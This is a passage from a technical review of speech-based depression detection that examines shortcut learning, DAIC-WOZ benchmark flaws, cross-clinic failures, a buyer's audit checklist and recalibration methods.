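The zero weight is weaker evidence than it looks. The team tried 19 thresholds and weights in steps of 0.1, and chose among the resulting 1,254 combinations using data from 33 people, 12 of them depressed. Replacing a few participants could have changed the weights. With 45 people in the test group, the 95% interval for the final score runs from 0.51 to 0.81. Kang and colleagues also warn that sound may be weak only with their classifier and this group of participants.

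Much of turn-taking is prosody, including the pauses and slow answers already linked to depression. The WavLM embedding that received no weight was averaged over each utterance, and it describes the quality of the voice much better than the length of its silences. But some of the 24 measures also describe the interviewer's turns, and a human operator controlled the interviewer, so part of the signal may come from the operator's reactions.

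*From Sparse Representations to Behavioral Insights for Multimodal Depression Assessment* (2026) describes a system that uses video as well as audio. Audio contributed more than any other input, and the most influential cues included long pauses and reduced speech dynamics. The paper takes this as evidence that the model avoids superficial correlations, but a measure of importance shows only what a model relies on. Long pauses could still reflect sedation, age or speaking an unfamiliar language.

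Other comparisons show little difference between speech and text. *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025), which covers several depression datasets, reports an average F1 (weighted by group size) of 76.6% for speech models and 76.7% for text models. The best speech model, WavLM-Large, averaged 81.2%, so the choice of speech model mattered far more than the choice between speech and text. Nurfidausi and colleagues got their best results by combining speech and text with recordings of brain activity.

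If an interviewer asks about mood and sleep, a text classifier can use the answers much as a clinician uses a questionnaire. It may then have high overall accuracy but still fail with people who conceal their symptoms, the group for whom voice analysis is supposed to be most useful. Developers who claim that their tools work for this group need to report results from sound alone. For example, Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, evaluated a model that uses both the meaning and the sound of speech, so its overall performance cannot be attributed to the voice alone.

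## Checking whether the classifier relies on shortcuts

A classifier can score well on a dataset without detecting depression. Training favours any cue that correlates with the label, including a particular person's voice, the background noise of one clinic or the questions an interviewer asked. These cues are called shortcuts, and they usually stop working with new people in a new place. Most published checks for shortcuts use the DAIC-WOZ interviews, which have problems of their own.

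### Speaker identity

Developers often cut each interview into short segments to get more training examples. If they split the segments at random into training and test sets, the same people appear in both. Each person in DAIC-WOZ gave one interview and has one PHQ-8 score, so a classifier can label test segments correctly by recognising a person's voice and repeating that person's training label.

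In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps a classifier to have the same speakers in its training and test data. They removed the interviewer's speech from the 189 DAIC-WOZ recordings, cut the rest into 6,545 segments and set aside the 1,428 segments from 38 people. Half of each of these people's segments, 714 in all, became the test set. The team then built two training sets of 5,117 segments each. The first came entirely from the other 151 people. For the second, they replaced 714 of those segments with the unused half of the 38 test speakers' segments. The test set was the same for both, so only the speaker overlap differed.

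The table gives accuracy in both conditions for some of the classifiers. "Frozen" means the team left the pretrained network unchanged, and "fine-tuned" means they continued training it on the depression labels. The last column shows how often the system correctly identified the speaker when the training and test sets shared speakers. Guessing would be correct 2.63% of the time.

| Classifier | Speakers overlap (%) | New speakers (%) | Speaker named correctly (%) |
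|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, frozen | 76.75 | 54.06 | 95.94 |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned | 97.65 | 58.74 | 90.95 |
| The same, with adversarial training | 94.78 | 62.36 | 67.25 |
| wav2vec 2.0, all layers combined, fine-tuned | 98.31 | 70.31 | 94.96 |
| The same, with adversarial training | 96.49 | 66.57 | 88.66 |
| XLS-R with eGeMAPS, fine-tuned | 66.99 | 58.68 | 4.62 |

The fine-tuned wav2vec classifier's accuracy fell from 97.65% to 58.74% when it was tested on speakers who were not in its training data. Another of the team's classifiers had an accuracy of 54.76% and an F1 of 0.7077 in both conditions. A classifier would get exactly those scores by giving all 714 segments the same answer, if that answer were right for 391 of them. The fine-tuned classifier therefore beat a constant answer by only four percentage points on new speakers.

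The best result on new speakers, 70.31%, may reflect some real signal, but the segments come from only 38 people, whom the team selected once. If we count people instead of segments, the 95% interval is about 56% to 85% for this result and about 43% to 74% for the 58.74% result.

Adversarial training is a common attempt to remove speaker identity. The developers add a second classifier that tries to name the speaker from the embedding, and they train the network to minimise

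L = L_depression − λ L_speaker

where each L is the error on that task and λ sets the balance between them. The network improves its score by making depression easier to predict and the speaker harder to name. In the fine-tuned wav2vec classifier, this reduced speaker identification from 90.95% to 67.25%, still about 25 times the chance rate. Accuracy on new speakers rose by less than four points. In the version that combined all layers, it fell by almost four. A vendor's statement that its model is "speaker-invariant" therefore needs a measured speaker-identification score behind it.

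Each person gave only one interview, so all of their segments share a room, a microphone position and a level of background noise. The classifier may have relied on these recording conditions as much as on the speaker's voice, so the experiment can't show that the voice itself was the shortcut.

Yeh and colleagues describe the overlapping condition as a model of repeated diagnosis, in which the clinic already has a patient's earlier recordings. This description is generous, because a returning patient makes a new recording and their health may have changed. A classifier that has learned to associate a particular patient's voice with depression would keep flagging that patient after recovery.

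Overlap doesn't always inflate accuracy much, so a buyer who compares only accuracy can miss the problem. When Sha and colleagues tested the effect of overlap on their nearest-neighbour classifier, average accuracy rose only from 65% to 67%, but sensitivity rose from 42% to 60% and Youden's J from 0.11 to 0.28.

Finding the same people in a study's training and evaluation data also doesn't prove that the voice contains no signal. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), this overlap had inflated the performance of voice classifiers for Parkinson's disease, but they still reached an AUC of about 0.69 to 0.78 when the researchers kept each person in only one of the two sets. Of the 66 depression papers using DAIC-WOZ that Danylenko and Unold examined, at least six had overlap, and another 16 described their methods too vaguely to tell.

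### Silence and background sound

Jouaiti and Ma cite a study in which a classifier detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of recordings in the Pitt corpus, which is used in dementia research. Silence should not reveal whether someone is ill, so the patients' recordings must have differed from the others in some way unrelated to speech, such as the equipment used.

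They looked for the same problem in five datasets, including the 275 interviews of the extended DAIC-WOZ. For each dataset, they trained the same type of classifier on the first second of each recording, on the parts without speech, and on the full recording. In 84% of the depression interviews, the first second contained no speech, and in the rest it often contained the experimenter's voice. They reported the weighted F1, which averages the two groups' F1 scores in proportion to group size.

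| Features, depression interviews | First second | Non-speech parts | Full recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComParE | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| eGeMAPS | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

It is tempting to read the first row as proof that the classifier detects depression from silence. But 76% of the people in this version of the dataset are labelled "not depressed", and a program that always gives that answer does just as well. Its precision for the non-depressed group is 0.76 and its recall is 1, so

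F1 (not depressed) = 2 × 0.76 × 1 / (0.76 + 1) = 0.86

Its F1 for the depressed group is zero. The weighted F1 is therefore 0.76 × 0.86 + 0.24 × 0 = 0.66.

The ComParE classifier thus found little usable signal in any of the three conditions. A strong shortcut would have raised the silence score well above 0.66, as it did in the Pitt corpus. A weak signal could still be present, since a classifier with 50% sensitivity and 70% specificity would also score 0.67. The 0.66 baseline is approximate because Jouaiti and Ma made their own test group of about 55 people. If 30% of that group were depressed, always giving the same answer would score 0.58.

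The scores of 0.74 and 0.75 for the other features are more suspicious. The first second seldom contains any of the participant's speech, so any real signal behind these scores must come from something else. They may also be due to chance, since a score of 0.75 from 55 people is uncertain by about 0.11 either way. The first-second and full-recording scores match to two decimal places for all three feature sets, which is odd enough that someone should check the code before relying on either set of scores.

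Other datasets in the study give better evidence of shortcuts. NeuroVoz has 54 Spanish speakers with Parkinson's disease and 58 without, so giving the same answer for everyone would score only about 0.35, and guessing at random about 0.50. The ComParE classifier scored 0.71 on the non-speech parts and 0.72 on the full recordings. In TORGO, a dataset on dysarthria (slurred or weak speech caused by a neurological condition), eGeMAPS features scored 0.90 on the non-speech parts and 0.82 on the full recordings. Equalising the volume of the recordings didn't lower the non-speech score, which was then 0.92. However, TORGO has only 15 speakers, so the test group was about three people.

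UCLASS, a collection of recordings of people who stutter, has no healthy group, so Jouaiti and Ma tested whether the classifier could identify where each recording was made. With wav2vec features, it scored 0.89 on the non-speech parts and 0.85 on the full recordings. If a clinic recorded its patients in one building and its healthy volunteers in another, a classifier could tell the groups apart by the building rather than by signs of illness.

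The result was different for MDVR-KCL, a British Parkinson's dataset. ComParE scored 0.87 on the full recordings and 0.52 on the non-speech parts, as we would hope. But after noise reduction, the non-speech score rose to 0.87. The dataset has 37 people, with about seven in the test group, so either result could be due to chance.

### The interviewer's questions

In DAIC-WOZ, a person in another room controls the interviewer, an animated character called Ellie. Ellie has 191 set prompts, and which ones she uses depends on what the participant has said. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) showed that a classifier can predict the depression label from her prompts alone.

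They trained text classifiers on either the participants' words or Ellie's, and tested them on the 35 validation interviews, 12 of them with depressed people. A graph network, which links interviews through the words they contain, had a macro-F1 of 0.85 with the participants' words and 0.88 with Ellie's, which corresponds to five and four mistakes. Longformer, a transformer, scored 0.72 and 0.84, or nine and five mistakes. The participants' answers may be more informative than this comparison suggests, but a classifier given only Ellie's words should not have done so well.

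In one interview, Ellie asks whether the participant has ever been diagnosed with depression, and the participant says yes. She then asks how long ago that was, whether the participant still goes to therapy and why they stopped. The classifier relied on follow-up questions like these, which Ellie mostly asks after a yes, and ignored the question about diagnosis, which she also asks people who answer no. Most of the follow-up questions come in the second half of the interview. A transformer trained on Ellie's words from that half scored 0.84, the same as with the whole interview, while one trained on the first half scored 0.60.

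A past diagnosis is evidence that someone may be depressed now, so the cue is informative. But a clinician who has asked about past diagnoses already knows the answer. A tool that only detects the follow-up questions gives the clinician no new information, and it will fail in any conversation that doesn't follow Ellie's script.

In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, the same group (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) later tested more datasets and found an even larger effect in the Androids Corpus, where psychiatrists had diagnosed the patients. Longformer scored 0.98 with the interviewer's words and 0.79 with the participant's. The interviewers had been told to say as little as possible. The prompts most useful for classification were about family, work and the past week. Perhaps the interviewers spoke differently to people they knew to be patients.

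The advantage of using Ellie's words mostly disappeared on the held-out DAIC-WOZ test set. Longformer scored 0.53 with Ellie's words and 0.68 with the participants', while the graph network scored 0.62 with Ellie's and 0.59 with the participants'. The original finding therefore holds for the validation set that many papers report, but Ellie's prompts are a less reliable shortcut on new interviews than the 2024 scores suggest.

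All of this evidence comes from transcripts. A voice tool could have the same problem if it analyses both sides of a call, because a clinician who suspects depression may speak more gently or leave longer gaps. Danylenko and Unold consider this effect plausible but untested. Of the 66 papers they reviewed, 28 included the interviewer's turns in the input, and another 17 didn't make clear whether they had.

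### Emotional wording

Words can also influence a classifier that is meant to use only the sound of the voice. A learned embedding contains information about speech sounds, and therefore about some of the words the person said. If depressed people in the training data talk more about sad things, the classifier can learn to detect those topics instead of differences in how they sound.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DepFlow*, used a language model to rate the sentiment of 9,234 utterances in the DAIC-WOZ training interviews. It rated 36.2% of depressed people's utterances as negative, compared with 30.2% of healthy people's. The authors call this a strong coupling, but for a single utterance it is weak. Their chi-square value of 38.03 gives a Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, of

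V = √(38.03 / 9,234) = 0.06

The difference could matter more over a whole interview. Participants averaged about 86 utterances each, and if everyone within each group were equally likely to speak negatively, the two groups' shares of negative utterances would differ by about 1.2 standard deviations. The true separation must be smaller because people within each group vary.

To break the link, the team generated artificial speech that combined a depressed person's way of speaking with neutral or cheerful text, and added it to the training data. Macro-F1 rose in all three classifiers they tried, in one case from 0.514 to 0.577. The improved classifiers still missed more than half of the depressed people in the test set. The researchers also didn't test them on people who hide their depression behind cheerful language, which is the situation the method is meant for.

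A more direct test compares passages from the same person. Ishikawa and Duke (2026, *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*) used a language model to find passages where participants talked a lot about symptoms and passages where they hardly mentioned them. The person's PHQ-8 score is the same in both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the text classifier's score was 0.42 higher for the symptom-heavy passages, while the audio classifier's score barely changed (−0.004).

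That particular audio classifier evidently did not react to the topic, which is reassuring. But the result doesn't show that it detected depression, because a classifier that gives everyone nearly the same score would also pass.

Newer systems that use audio-language models deliberately combine evidence from sound and words. *ParaCalib* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model takes an utterance and generates a description of how it sounds, and a second model rates that description for vocal signs of depression on a scale of 0 to 100. When the researchers kept the description of the voice the same and changed only the accompanying words, the rating was 8.6 points higher with depressive words than with neutral ones. They regard this as a strength because a long pause means different things in different sentences, but it is a weakness for a buyer who wants a measure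 that doesn't depend on what patients disclose.

In the same study, conventional acoustic methods performed poorly on DAIC-WOZ when tested on new speakers. Ten acoustic systems had average AUCs between 0.40 and 0.58, while a classifier based on the transcript reached 0.735. The new system reached 0.833, which fell to 0.779 after the team removed the explicit content of the words from the descriptions. The 0.779 may reflect a signal in the voice that other methods miss, but it may also still reflect the words, because the model generated the descriptions from audio that included them.

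### Problems with DAIC-WOZ as a benchmark

Because so many studies use DAIC-WOZ, any quirk in its 189 interviews can reappear across the literature as if independent teams had confirmed it.

Some of the quirks in the data are simple errors. *Integrating Large Language Models into a Tri-Modal Architecture for Automated Depression Classification* (2024) reports that every audio file included research assistants talking before the interview began. Two files had long interruptions, one of them from an assistant's phone. Four transcripts were out of sync with the audio, three lacked the interviewer's words, and one person with a PHQ-8 score of 10 was labelled "not depressed". Kang and colleagues excluded these ten sessions, but a team that doesn't know about these errors may train on the wrong speaker's voice.

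The labels of the extended version are less reliable. Jouaiti and Ma count 66 depressed people among the 275, while Ishikawa and Duke's results imply 86, so at least 20 people must have different labels in the two studies. Watawana and colleagues also found labels that contradicted the questionnaire scores and corrected them. A classifier that always answers "not depressed" would get a weighted F1 of 0.66 with 66 depressed people but 0.56 with 86, so scores from studies with different labels aren't comparable.

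The speaker's sex is another possible shortcut. In the training set used in *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features* (Bailey and Plumbley, 2020), 39% of the women are depressed but only 22% of the men. A classifier can gain accuracy by detecting a female voice, which is much easier than detecting depression. When Bailey and Plumbley retrained an existing network with equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed men and women, its macro-F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.539. Most of the loss was among depressed women. The training set shrank only from 62 interviews to 56, so a lack of data is unlikely to be the main reason, but the validation set had only 35 people, so chance could have had a large effect. The scores of networks that used the raw waveform changed much less.

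*Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025) reports that depression is about equally common among women (29.2%) and men (30.4%) in the official test set. A classifier that relies on sex should therefore do worse there than in training. This is another reason to ask for test results instead of validation results.

The official DAIC-WOZ test set is too small to rank good classifiers. Ishikawa and Duke compared 96 configurations on the extended version of the dataset. The one that did best in cross-validation came 20th on the 56-person test set, and the one that did best on the test set had come 41st in cross-validation. When they repeatedly resampled the test participants, the test-set winner came first only 32% of the time. A vendor's claim to have the best published score on DAIC-WOZ is therefore almost no evidence that its classifier is better than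 other good ones.

### An audit to request

A buyer can ask the vendor, or preferably an independent group with access to the data, for the following results. Each should come with the number of people tested and a confidence interval.

1. **Accuracy on new speakers.** Ask for proof that no person contributed recordings to both the training and the test data, for example a list of coded speaker numbers for each set.
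2. **The score of a constant answer.** This belongs beside every accuracy or F1 figure, calculated on the same test group.
3. **A classifier trained on silence.** It should use clips of equal length, because the total amount of silence reflects how much the person paused, which may be a real sign of depression. Its AUC should be close to 0.5.
4. **A classifier trained on background facts.** Give it only sex, age, recording device, site, date and time of day. If it does about as well as the voice tool, the tool may have learned nothing else.
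5. **Results for each side of the conversation.** The tool should work with the interviewer removed, and a classifier trained on the interviewer alone should fail.
6. **Results with the words held constant.** Everyone can read the same neutral text. For free speech, compare each person's score when they talk about symptoms with their score when they talk about something else.

The third and fifth checks require training a new classifier. Running the finished tool on silence shows only how it responds to silence, and it may respond quite differently to the same background noise under speech.

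A failed check does not always disqualify a tool. If a classifier can predict depression from the interviewer's words, the dataset contains a shortcut, but the voice tool may not be using it. The vendor should then remove the cue, retrain the tool and report how well it still performs.

A pass does not rule out shortcuts too small for the audit to detect. With 50 depressed and 50 non-depressed people, the 95% interval around an AUC of 0.5 runs from about 0.39 to 0.61, so the silence test could easily miss a modest leak. With 500 in each group, the interval narrows to between 0.46 and 0.54. The silence test can also miss differences between microphones, which change the sound of a voice even when the background is too quiet to reveal them.

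Passing all six checks would not prove that the tool detects depression. Sedating medication, poor sleep and other illnesses also change a patient's voice, and the checks would not show whether the tool is responding to those instead. The audit also uses recordings from the vendor's own data, so it can't replace a test at another clinic.

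## Testing the tool at another clinic

A voice classifier can perform well on new speakers from one clinic and fail at the next, because the microphones, patients and questions all change. In the clearest example, the AUC was 0.93 at one German hospital and 0.63 at a second.

### From Aachen to Oldenburg

In 2024, Menne and colleagues reported a classifier that used ten speech features to separate 44 patients with major depression from 52 healthy volunteers, with an AUC of 0.93. Participants were recorded at the university hospital in Aachen as they told a positive and a negative story from their lives. The team tested the classifier on each person after training it on the others, so each test voice was new, but every recording came from the same clinic.

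In August 2026 the team published a harder test. They trained new classifiers on the Aachen recordings and ran them on 20 patients and 19 healthy volunteers who had told the same kinds of story in Oldenburg. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Information used | AUC in Oldenburg (95% interval) | Patients flagged, of 20 | Healthy people flagged, of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
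| Age, sex and education | 0.67 (0.50 to 0.84) | 13 | 5 |
| BDI-II | 0.82 (0.67 to 0.94) | 11 | 0 |
| Speech | 0.63 (0.52 to 0.75) | 19 | 13 |
| Speech, corrected for age and education | 0.59 (0.43 to 0.74) | 13 | 9 |
| BDI-II and speech | 0.83 (0.67 to 0.95) | 14 | 3 |
| BDI-II and corrected speech | 0.76 (0.60 to 0.91) | 12 | 6 |

The speech classifier did no better than one that used only each person's age, sex and years of education. Education was probably the most useful of the three. At both clinics, patients had about two years less education than volunteers. The two groups in Aachen had the same average age, so a classifier trained there could learn little from age.

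After the team removed the effects of age and education from the speech features, the AUC was 0.59, with an interval that includes chance. Even this correction is uncertain, because the team estimated it from people with an average age of 26 and applied it to people around 40, and voices may age differently over that range.

The speech classifier had a sensitivity of 95% but a specificity of only 32%. It flagged 32 of the 39 people, including 13 of the 19 healthy volunteers. The classifier was a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. Its AUC is exactly the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which happens when a classifier gives only two different scores, so raising the threshold would not have helped.

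A rule learned from one feature in Aachen could flag nearly every healthy volunteer in Oldenburg. In Aachen, shimmer in the negative story averaged 12.7% in healthy volunteers and 14.7% in patients. A decision tree might flag anyone above the midpoint, 13.7%. If shimmer follows a normal distribution in each group, this rule would flag 64% of the patients and 34% of the volunteers in Aachen. But healthy volunteers in Oldenburg averaged 16.9%, so the rule would flag 95% of them and 65% of the patients there.

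The change of clinic may not explain the whole drop from 0.93 to 0.63. The 2024 classifier used a different algorithm, and the Oldenburg patients were less ill, with an average BDI-II score of 16 compared with 26 in Aachen. Milder cases are harder to detect at any clinic. Uy and colleagues describe a study by Vilenchik and colleagues in which a voice classifier barely beat a baseline in an ordinary clinical sample, but did much better when the researchers kept only people with the most extreme distress scores. The Aachen patients were also more likely to be taking antidepressants (68% compared with 27%), and participants there told their stories after a brain scan.

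The team tried five algorithms for each set of inputs and reported the one with the highest AUC. If they chose it using the Oldenburg results, 0.63 is slightly too high. At least one author is affiliated with ki:elements, a German speech-analysis company whose software extracted the features. The company has little reason to publish a poor result, which makes this one more credible.

Adding speech to the BDI-II barely changed the AUC, from 0.820 to 0.825. The combination found three more patients and wrongly flagged three healthy volunteers, so the number of people it classified correctly stayed at 30. Menne and colleagues regard this as a better balance between sensitivity and specificity. The classifier had learned its questionnaire cut-off from the more severely ill patients in Aachen, so a lower cut-off might have achieved the same balance without recording speech. With the corrected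 speech features, the combination found only one more patient than the questionnaire alone and wrongly flagged six volunteers.

### Features that depended on the clinic

Menne and colleagues conclude that timing and spectral features are fairly robust across the two clinics, while jitter and shimmer are not. Their measurements support the conclusion about jitter and shimmer better than the one about timing and spectral features.

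| Feature | Aachen, healthy | Aachen, depressed | Oldenburg, healthy | Oldenburg, depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shimmer, negative story (%) | 12.7 | 14.7 | 16.9 | 14.7 |
| Five-cycle jitter, negative story (%) | 1.16 | 1.40 | 1.75 | 1.56 |
| First MFCC, positive story | 85 | 102 | 105 | 102 |
| First MFCC, negative story | 86 | 99 | 103 | 100 |

Shimmer was higher in patients than in healthy people in Aachen and lower in Oldenburg. The paper describes this as a technical artefact of the recording conditions. But if the Samsung tablet in Oldenburg had raised everyone's shimmer by the same amount, patients would still have had more of it than healthy people. To reverse the difference, something must have affected the two Oldenburg groups unequally, such as their distance from the tablet, the noise in the room or the kind of depression the patients had, but the study can't show what it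 was.

The first MFCC follows the same pattern as shimmer. It comes first in the paper's list of differences between patients and healthy people, yet in Oldenburg the patients had slightly lower values than the volunteers. The overall difference comes from Aachen, which supplied 96 of the 135 participants. The statistical model adjusted for each clinic's average level, but that can't show an effect at both clinics. The third MFCC is a better candidate for a robust marker. It was higher in patients overall, and its link with diagnosis did not differ significantly between the clinics, although with only 39 people in Oldenburg the study could easily have missed a difference.

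The pooled correlation between shimmer in the positive story and BDI-II scores is misleading for the same reason. For one version of shimmer, the correlation was 0.33 in Aachen and −0.03 in Oldenburg.

The evidence on timing is also weaker than it looks. Patients' pauses added up to more time mostly because their stories were longer. They did not pause more often. In the negative story, the averages work out at about 2.3 pauses per second for patients and 2.6 for healthy people. None of the measures that allow for story length, such as pause rate, average pause length and the share of time spent speaking, appears among the significant differences. Patients did speak in slightly longer unbroken stretches, but in the negative story, longer stretches went with more severe depression in Aachen (a correlation of 0.43) and with milder depression in Oldenburg (−0.23).

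### Other languages and other illnesses

Researchers have known about this problem for at least a decade. In *Cross-corpus depression prediction from speech*, Mitra, Shriberg and colleagues (2015) trained models on German recordings and applied them to American patients hospitalized for suicide risk. Some of the models' predictions correlated with the patients' depression scores. The most useful features differed between read and spontaneous speech, so a model could fail when the speaking task changes, even if the language stays the same.

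*Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, a recent study, trained two simple classifiers on English interviews. Both labelled all ten Mandarin test speakers healthy, though five were depressed. With Mandarin speakers added to the training data, the same classifiers found three of the five. The study then trained a network to place depressed speakers of both languages close together in its embedding, which raised F1 from 0.622 to 0.640 in a test on 52 Mandarin speakers. Flagging all 52 as depressed would have scored 0.613, because 23 of them were.

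Some better results are weaker evidence than they appear because of who was in the test group. Gonzalez-Machorro, Reichel and colleagues (2025), in *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis*, trained classifiers on DAIC-WOZ and tested them on Swiss German speakers with multiple sclerosis, a disease that can itself slow and slur speech. They report a balanced accuracy of 66%, or 74% after selecting the best features. But only four of the 50 Swiss participants were depressed. The published percentages fit a test group with 17 depressed people, which suggests that the team added the 13 from the DAIC-WOZ test set.

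The best classifier found all 13 depressed people when tested on DAIC-WOZ alone, and 13 of 17 when tested on the combined group. If the team used the same trained classifier both times, as the matching features, algorithm and training data suggest, it missed all four depressed people with multiple sclerosis. The 74% would then reflect performance on Americans without the disease. The researchers warn that they can't separate the effects of language, recording conditions and illness. Some of them work for the speech-analysis company audEERING, and the drug company Biogen partly funded the study.

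*Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* reports more encouraging results. Its models trained on English datasets mostly had weighted F1 scores above 70% on other datasets, while those trained on the small Chinese dataset MODMA transferred poorly. These results cover dementia as well as depression, and they provide little evidence about the voice alone because the system uses words as well as sound.

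The strongest contrary result for voice alone comes from Brazil. *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages* trained seven models on messages from 86 people and tested them on 74 people from another institution. When women described their past week, the best model missed one of 15 depressed women and wrongly flagged two of 21 healthy ones. Even the worst model had a balanced accuracy of 83%. Results for men were worse, at 61% to 75%, probably because the training data included only eight depressed men.

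These figures are probably too high, because the team appears to have chosen each model's cut-off to best separate the people in the test group. A clinic has to fix its cut-off before it knows who is depressed. The test also compared patients who had moderately severe depression on average with volunteers who had no mental disorder. Still, seven models are unlikely to have done this well in women by chance, and the study is worth repeating independently with fixed cut-offs.

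*Unraveling the associations between voice pitch and major depressive disorder*, a multisite study of Chinese women with recurrent depression, is also encouraging. It used a two-stage design to remove differences between sites, and 16 pitch features were still associated with depression in an independent group. A classifier using these features had an AUC of 0.90. But only 11 of them were linked to current symptoms. The others may reflect a lasting predisposition, so a tool that used them could flag women who had recovered. The study included only women with recurrent illness, so it doesn't show how well the features would detect a first episode or depression in men.

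### A larger test, with two questionnaires

Kintsugi trained its open-source model on calls from about 35,000 people, the largest training set in any of these tests. In *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*, Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues (2026) ran the model unchanged on DAIC-WOZ and its extension, and the AUC was 0.71 on both. Because the two sets overlap, these results are closer to one confirmation than two. They are still well above chance, and they come from a team outside the company.

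The same model was far less reliable in pregnant women. Wiley and colleagues recruited women in the United States who were about 22 weeks pregnant, and 136 of them gave recordings long enough for the model. Each woman completed the PHQ-8 and a modified version of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale (EPDS), which focuses more on sadness, worry and crying and less on bodily symptoms. The model's AUC was 0.51 against the PHQ-8, about chance level, and 0.65 against the EPDS.

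The women, the recordings and the model were the same, so the difference must come from the questionnaires. Wiley and colleagues suggest that pregnancy disturbs sleep, appetite and energy, which raises PHQ-8 scores in women who aren't depressed. This is plausible but unproven. The researchers had not planned the comparison, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.25, and their version of the EPDS used non-standard answer options. The result is a good reason to ask which questionnaire a vendor used, but it doesn't justify choosing the one that gives the best score.

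Against the EPDS, the model's AUC was 0.65 when women talked about their pregnancy, 0.60 when they talked about something else and 0.54 when they read a set passage. Wiley and colleagues point out that free speech about personal experience is closest to the model's training data. Another possible reason is that the model, which is built on a speech recogniser trained to identify words (Whisper), uses what women say as well as how they sound. It may do worse on the set passage because everyone reads the same words. The intervals for the three tasks overlap, and the team did not test the differences.

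### Training on several sites

The most obvious remedy is to train on recordings from many clinics, so that no single microphone or group of patients dominates the data. This can make the problem worse if the clinics have different rates of depression.

*A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling, 2026) combined five datasets in English, Mandarin and Italian, with 590 speakers in total. When models were trained on a mix of all five datasets and tested on new speakers, six kinds of speech features gave AUCs between 0.63 and 0.73. When models were trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth, the AUCs fell to between 0.43 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing (0.5).

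A classifier can get a good score on mixed data by recognising where a recording comes from. In the Italian dataset 52% of people were depressed, compared with 11% in one of the Mandarin sets. Polak and colleagues calculated the AUC of a program that knows only each person's dataset and gives everyone in it the same score, the dataset's rate of depression:

AUC = [Σ PⱼNₖ (where rate j > rate k) + ½ Σ PⱼNₖ (where the rates are equal)] / PN

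Pⱼ is the number of depressed people in dataset j, Nₖ is the number of non-depressed people in dataset k, and P and N are the totals. In 60% of all pairs, the depressed person comes from the dataset with the higher rate, so the program ranks the pair correctly. In another 19%, both people come from the same dataset and the program guesses at random. The program therefore reaches an AUC of 0.60 + 0.19 / 2, or about 0.70, without using any speech.

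Speech classifiers easily learned this shortcut, since simple models identified the dataset from the recordings at least 97.5% of the time. When Polak and colleagues removed people from the datasets until each had the same rate of depression, most of the gap between the mixed test and the new-dataset test disappeared. Removing a similar number of people without changing the rates had almost no effect.

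Balancing the rates makes the test more reliable but doesn't improve the classifier's performance at a new site. Kintsugi's result suggests that training on tens of thousands of people helps more than combining five small datasets, but the studies also differ in language, model and questionnaire. A vendor that trains on several clinics should therefore leave out one whole clinic at a time and report the result for each.

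### Recalibrating for a new clinic

Recalibration adjusts a tool's scores for a new clinic without retraining the whole model. A common method takes the tool's probability p and fits two numbers, a and b, to local patients whose condition the clinic already knows:

ln[p′ / (1 − p′)] = a + b ln[p / (1 − p)]

Here p′ is the adjusted probability. If the new clinic differs only in how common depression is, b stays at 1 and a corrects for the difference. Suppose half of the people in the training data were depressed, compared with 10% at the clinic. The baseline odds are then 1 to 1 in the training data and 1 to 9 at the clinic, so the odds from each score must be divided by nine. A score of 0.60 means odds of 1.5 to 1, which become about 0.17 to 1, or a probability of 14%. A clinic that used the original 60% would greatly overestimate the risk.

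As long as b is positive, recalibration leaves everyone in the same order, so the AUC does not change. It can correct a tool that scores everyone too high, but not one that ranks people wrongly.

Adjusting the features before they reach the classifier has a similar limit. A clinic can measure local healthy volunteers and express each patient's shimmer as a distance from the volunteers' average. The average patient would then be 0.8 standard deviations above the healthy average in Aachen and 1.1 below it in Oldenburg. This removes the difference between the two clinics' healthy groups, but patients still differ from healthy volunteers in opposite directions.

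Further training on local patients can change how a model ranks them. Karlin and colleagues tuned a model from the company Ellipsis Health on 1,336 calls to a US health insurer and tested it on 671 others, without giving the company the questionnaire scores for the test calls. The AUC was between 0.79 and 0.83, depending on the PHQ-8 cut-off. This is good evidence that a tuned model can work on new callers to the same service. However, they did not report how the model performed before tuning, so we can't tell how much the tuning helped. The model also used words as well as sound, so the result doesn't show how well sound works alone.

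Research on Parkinson's disease supports this. *Adapting Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Dysarthria Detection in Parkinson's Disease* (2026) found a severe imbalance between sensitivity and specificity when classifiers were applied to a new language, and most of it disappeared once the training data included patients who spoke that language. But training on local data is not always enough. Wiley and colleagues also trained a model from scratch on about 300 pregnant women, and it did no better than chance on other women from the same study.

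A clinic that adjusts a tool should test it on different patients from those used for the adjustment. The test group should be much larger than Oldenburg's. If the true AUC is 0.70, testing 20 people with the condition and 20 without gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.86. With 100 of each, the interval is about 0.63 to 0.77.

The clinic also needs a way to notice when its recordings no longer resemble the training data. Wiley and colleagues found that the scores from Kintsugi's model looked much the same whether or not it could detect depression, so staff could not have used them to spot the failure. But a simple classifier could tell the pregnancy recordings from the DAIC-WOZ interviews with an AUC of 0.89. A vendor could run a similar check on incoming recordings and withhold the result for any that don't resemble the training data.

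### Comparing people with themselves

A personal baseline, made from the same person's earlier recordings on the same phone, avoids many differences between clinics.

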